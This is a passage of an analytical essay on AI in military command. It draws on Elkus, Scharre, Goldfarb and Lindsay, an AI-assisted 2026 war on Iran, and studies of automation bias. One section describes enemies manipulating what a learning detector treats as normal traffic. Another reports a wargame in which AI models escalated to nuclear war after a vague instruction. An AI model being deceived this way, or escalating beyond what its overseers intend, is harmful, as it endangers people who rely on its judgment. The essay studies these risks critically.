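This is closer to technological determinism than any of Robert Work's arguments for the third offset. The memo does direct commanders to develop new ways of fighting along with the software, which was Work's point about the German army of 1940. It also calls for measures of "mission impact" as well as speed. But it does not specify which political aims faster operations would serve.

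One of the seven projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulations. Simulation could let military AI practice much as AlphaGo did, losing millions of battles without casualties. It would also bring back the problem that Elkus saw in Millennium Challenge, because a program that trains against a predictable simulated enemy will learn to beat that particular enemy.

### The war on Iran

Seven weeks after the memo, on February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the main American system, which began in 2017 as Project Maven, a way to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. By 2026 the software company Palantir had turned it into the Maven Smart System, which combined radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture. An officer could pick a target on the screen,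 see which unit was best placed to hit it, and get a proposed route and choice of weapon. Claude, part of the system since late 2024, helped produce ranked lists of targets and draw up new ones from damage reports within minutes. The Pentagon's chief AI officer called this "revolutionary".

The US campaign against Iran was fast, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM, the command running the war, counted more than 11,000 by March 28 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) also reports the Pentagon's figures for the first ten days, an 83 percent fall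 in Iranian drone attacks and a 90 percent fall in missile attacks. It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The speed did not bring victory. On March 11 President Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target", and in July Cooper told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported for Newsweek that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Elkus's vending machine fairly describes that mistake, since Washington kept launching strikes and Iran did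 not surrender.

O'Connor also compares the Vincennes with the war's worst known error, an American missile strike that destroyed a girls' school in Minab on the first day. He gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, while Klare puts it above 170. The building had once belonged to a military base, and a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials told the New York Times in March that human error was more likely to blame than new technology. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its own findings.

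Elkus was right that the Vincennes disaster would remain relevant, but it differs from the failure at Minab. The cruiser's crew had correct data and misread it while they believed they were under attack. At Minab the data was out of date, and nobody on the American side had to fire within minutes. The hurry came from the pace the planners had chosen. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

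Advocates of Maven have claimed that it makes targeting more accurate. Shabibi's investigation for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), found no evidence for this. A rise in civilian deaths doesn't prove that AI caused it, since a military that carries out more strikes will probably kill more civilians even if its accuracy stays the same. But that doesn't excuse a system whose main benefit is more strikes. Since the Minab strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

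### Scharre and Ferguson on how far war is changing

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, believes AI will transform war, though probably over decades. In the center's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published in the first week of the war, he compares AI to the industrial revolution, which increased the physical destruction armies could cause. He expects AI to do something similar for the mental side of war. He predicts that large swarms of drones will overwhelm human defenders, who will have to rely on their own machines, until people can no longer supervise everything the machines do.

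Scharre uses history much as Elkus recommended. He recalls that in 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile defences shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because the crews did not understand how the automated system worked. The Army then took Patriot largely out of action for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre concludes that armies need rules for AI because they will stop using weapons they can't trust. He thinks the Pentagon should adopt AI faster, and blames its delays on bureaucracy rather than ethics.

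Ferguson doubts that machines can replace large numbers of soldiers, though he doesn't call unmanned weapons futile. He argues that leaders will find a war fought by machines easier to start, because they expect few casualties of their own, and harder to stop. Once both sides have similar machines or have learned to counter them, he argues, the outcome will again depend on how many people each can send to fight. He thinks the United States is badly placed for this, with 1.28 million active-duty troops in 2024, about a million fewer than in 1989.

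The war on Iran is weak evidence for Ferguson's view. It began with a spectacular air campaign and has no end in sight, but the United States also struggled to end its wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, so AI may have had little to do with the failure to end this one. The war also doesn't test Scharre's prediction, because Iran had nothing comparable to Maven.

The war in Ukraine is a better test of both arguments because both sides have large numbers of drones. Ferguson cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and Scharre expects this sort of machine warfare to grow. At the start of 2024, Russia was training thousands of drone operators while still struggling to conscript enough soldiers.

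## How limits on machines and people affect military command

Neither a general nor a computer can examine every possible plan before choosing one, however much AI changes war. The economist Herbert Simon called this bounded rationality. Decision-makers pursue goals with limited time, information and computing power, so they have to settle for an answer that is good enough. Most people now use the term for human weaknesses, but Elkus suggests in the conference paper *Computational Approaches to Strategic Reasoning* that it may have started with military problems of the early Cold War that were too hard to solve exactly. Elkus wanted strategists to look at how a person or program searches for an answer, as well as the answer.

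### Chess, Go and DEFCON

In his December 2015 history essay, Elkus illustrated this with two board games. Chess has far too many possible sequences of moves for a player to check them all. Experts use heuristics to pick out the few moves worth considering, and researchers tried to give chess programs the same kind of knowledge.

Go programs used a different method, called Monte Carlo tree search. They play thousands of simulated games from the current position and count how often each first move leads to a win. They have to divide those simulations between moves that have done well so far and moves they have hardly tried. Elkus compared this to looking for the highest peak in a mountain range, where a climber can follow a path known to go up or try a new one that might lead higher.

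One common rule adds a bonus of √(ln N / n) to each move's win rate, where N is the total number of simulated games and n is the number that began with that move. Suppose move A has won 60 games out of 100 and move B has won 4 out of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, while B scores 0.40 + 0.69 = 1.09. The program tries B next, because ten games are too few to rule it out.

Elkus noted that scholars describe organisations in the same terms. An army that always sends its convoys down the same safe road learns nothing about the other roads. But a Go program can explore inside a computer with almost nothing at risk, while an army may lose people by exploring. The contrast between chess and Go is also more about search methods than about the games themselves, since in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a leading chess program using the type of search used in Go programs.

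The conference paper proposes studying these limits with DEFCON, a commercial computer game about nuclear war. Players place ground units and fleets without seeing where their opponents have put theirs. They then scout and fight at rising levels of intensity, and every game ends in a total nuclear exchange. Programmers can write their own players in C++ and have them compete automatically. These programs have to balance following a plan against reacting to surprises. A missile silo, for example, can launch missiles or shoot down incoming ones, but not both at once.

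Elkus called this a proof of concept, but the paper reports no win rates or other measured results. Its "most important finding", that everything from slime moulds to states can weigh only a limited number of choices, is also its starting assumption. DEFCON is an odd model of Cold War strategy, because a main aim of that strategy was to avoid the nuclear exchange that ends every game. Elkus admitted that the game was very unrealistic, and he wanted such programs mainly to develop theory.

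### Programs that follow the wrong instructions

Elkus warned that computers "do what you tell them to, not necessarily what you want them to". *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes what may be a recent case, a war game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own agendas and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and a nuclear war followed. A human diplomat given the same instruction would probably have assumed that it didn't cover starting a nuclear war.

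League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to know the cause. In Kenneth Payne's simulations, 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear weapons. Payne gave his players both goals and a menu of moves, so either the goals or the menu could explain the difference. Other analysts blame the models' training texts, which contain a lot about coercion and deterrence and much less about calming a crisis.

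A badly chosen measure of success can do as much damage as a badly worded order. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models in military decision-making, warns that programs rewarded for enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat old mistakes about attrition. American commanders made that mistake in Vietnam when they used body counts to measure progress. Elkus advised asking a program's designers what they had assumed about the situation before trusting its answers.

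In *How to Be Good*, a 2016 Slate essay about whose values a machine should serve, Elkus doubted that a machine could avoid the question by learning from human behaviour and films. He asked whether it would learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?*, Matt Scherer, who wrote the blog Law and AI, complained, as Conn did, that Elkus had misrepresented Stuart Russell. Scherer pointed out that Russell had often discussed how hard it is to make machines understand and care about human values, but he agreed that few values are universal and that the people working on AI safety were not a representative group.

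### Advice that commanders cannot check

Elkus also feared that commanders would act on recommendations without understanding how the software had reached them. Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean excessive trust in a machine and "algorithm aversion" to mean excessive distrust. The crew of the Vincennes showed algorithm aversion when they disregarded correct data from their own ship.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

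When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The raw figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they are shares of all clear-picture trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. Cadets also changed their minds nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

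Kahn and colleagues' finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials is probably misleading. It would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust, but they counted every failure to switch answers as a rejection, and their analysis seems to include many people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. They describe looking only at trials where the AI contradicted the person. However, with 236 cadets, five easy trials each and an AI adviser in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis has 516, nearly all of them.

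The study is encouraging about training, but the cadets could look at the aircraft again to check the advice, whereas Elkus was worried about a commander who has nothing to check it against. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight conditions. That shows caution in principle, but a survey about trust can't show whether the same officers would catch a bad recommendation in a crisis.

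Commanders may also get worse at catching software's mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop their intuition through practice and that deferring to software deprives them of it.

### Enemies who shape what a machine learns

Elkus cited the security researcher Fiona Higgins, who warned that an enemy could control what a learning machine observes. Suppose a program flags unusual traffic near a border and keeps updating its baseline for normal traffic. An enemy could drive empty trucks down the same road every night for a month, until the program stops flagging them, and then fill them with soldiers.

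This kind of deception also works on people. Egypt held repeated military exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. The danger with software is that many headquarters may use the same model, so a trick that works on one works on all of them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this algorithmic monoculture, and argue that it removes the differences in thinking that help people notice what a shared model has missed.

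### Programs that work against each other

Elkus describes a Pentagon system whose parts optimize for separate scores. In a hypothetical version, Army and Navy drones share a radio link, and a program for each service sets how its drones send video. Each program earns a point for every usable image its own drones deliver in an hour. Full-quality video produces more usable images but crowds the link.

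| | Navy sends compressed video | Navy sends full-quality video |
|---|---|---|
| Army sends compressed video | Army 10, Navy 10 (total 20) | Army 4, Navy 12 (total 16) |
| Army sends full-quality video | Army 12, Navy 4 (total 16) | Army 6, Navy 6 (total 12) |

The Army's program scores higher with full-quality video whatever the Navy's program does. It scores 6 instead of 4 if the Navy's program also chooses full quality, and 12 instead of 10 if it doesn't. The same is true for the Navy's program, so both choose full quality and the commander gets 12 images instead of 20, even though neither program has malfunctioned. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

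Scoring both programs on the total would solve the problem, because a switch to full quality always lowers the total. But someone would need the authority to impose that score on two services. And if dozens of programs shared one score, the credit assignment problem would return, because it would be hard to tell which programs were helping.

### Obstacles to human-machine teaming

Elkus returned to these limits in *Man, the Machine, and War* (November 2015), a War on the Rocks essay which discussed Robert Work's plan to team soldiers with machines. The idea goes back at least to the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 wanted people to set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. Elkus thought full automation was out of the question, because replacing people to make work easier often creates new problems. For instance, an operator who only watches a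 machine gets out of practice but still has to take over when something goes wrong.

Elkus also expected teaming to be hard for technical and psychological reasons. People struggle to work with programs that adapt, the AI of 2015 was narrow and brittle, and operators have limited attention however good the machine is. He thought that bureaucratic inertia might stop the plan, and that public opposition to machine decisions in war would cause legal trouble and put off talented engineers. Rivals could also copy the commercial technology. The human half of the team might get lost unless soldiers learned how the machines worked and programmers found ways to represent existing doctrine in software.

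Inertia proved less of an obstacle than Elkus feared, though this took a decade to become clear. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. It scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds, but people choose the targets.

The technology has also progressed. In September 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH-3, in which software and military staff from three countries worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable.

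Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and translated the written briefing for the tool in advance. Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. The colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for real operations.

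Even so, the result shows that a machine can ease a human limit. People and software started with the same 20 or so pages of documents, and under pressure the people forgot parts of them. But the figures compare software with people, so they don't show whether people and software together would do better than software alone. One participant called some of the machine's plans 80 percent solutions, which suggests people still had something to add. That may change, as it has in chess, where programs have become so strong since Work's favourite tournament that a human partner rarely improves their play.

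In an earlier round, DefenseScoop reports, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with error rates similar to those of people. That is some 300 options per problem, far more than a commander could read, so the tools also ranked them. A commander in a hurry still makes the final decision, but will choose from the top of the list and may never see a good plan that the software ranked 50th.

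Richards and Arrington want to use such tools to shrink headquarters, which would make them easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to detect. But they warn against cutting too many people, because spare staff keep a headquarters working when its network fails or it loses a section chief. They suggest the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first.

### The case from computer games

Scharre (2023) makes a much stronger claim for machines in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, arguing that they can already far outperform people at command and control, at least in games. His best evidence comes from StarCraft II and the team battle game Dota 2. Both hide information from players and make them balance immediate fights against long-term plans. A StarCraft player can choose from roughly 10²⁶ actions at any moment. The AI players had the same units and information as their opponents, so Scharre attributes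 their success to better decisions and coordination.

OpenAI's Dota 2 program won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public, although its makers had slowed its reactions to a human level. It tracked the whole map at once, while a person has to concentrate on one part, and it timed attacks by several characters so precisely that it wasted almost nothing. Commanders would like to have these abilities.

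Scharre acknowledges the program's weaknesses. It played a restricted version of Dota 2, and researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model whenever the game's developer added a character or changed the map. When an audience picked a poor team for it, the program stuck to its usual tactics and played badly. Scharre accepts that such brittleness could be fatal in combat, which has no rules. Elkus had made a similar point in 2015, arguing that players learn a game's fixed rules, while intelligence in the real world has to cope with changing conditions.

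This reply is weaker than it used to be. The Dota 2 program had to practise one game over and over, but the DASH-3 tools worked from a briefing on a scenario that was new to them, although the best one needed a lot of help with its data. But a game also helps a machine by defining what counts as winning.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) explain this difference more clearly than Elkus did. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. They use "judgment" to mean deciding what each outcome is worth, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy the tank. They argue that as machines make prediction easier, human judgment becomes more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

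Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best in logistics and administration, where data is plentiful and the goals are clear. Where the goals are clear but the data is poor, a machine may hit the wrong target with high confidence. Intelligence work and planning often have plenty of data but unclear goals, so people and machines should share them. Strategy and command usually lack both good data and clear goals, and they think people have the advantage there.

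They also expect that if software becomes good at solving one problem, enemies will try to change the problem, perhaps by avoiding battle and attacking alliances or public support instead. Wars could then become longer and less decisive, and the war on Iran has so far fitted that forecast. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI succeeds partly because companies operate under the rule of law and get many chances to train their systems, while wars are rare and unpredictable. He also joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, a prediction that has held up less well.

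The distinction does not prove that machines are incapable of judgment. A language model works by predicting text, but that text can include a recommendation about what to fight for. In League and Dawson's first two games, the AI players chose their own aims and kept out of war. A commander could ask a model for aims as easily as for routes. But even a very accurate prediction does not settle whether an aim is worth the sacrifices it requires, and in a democracy that decision belongs to an elected government.
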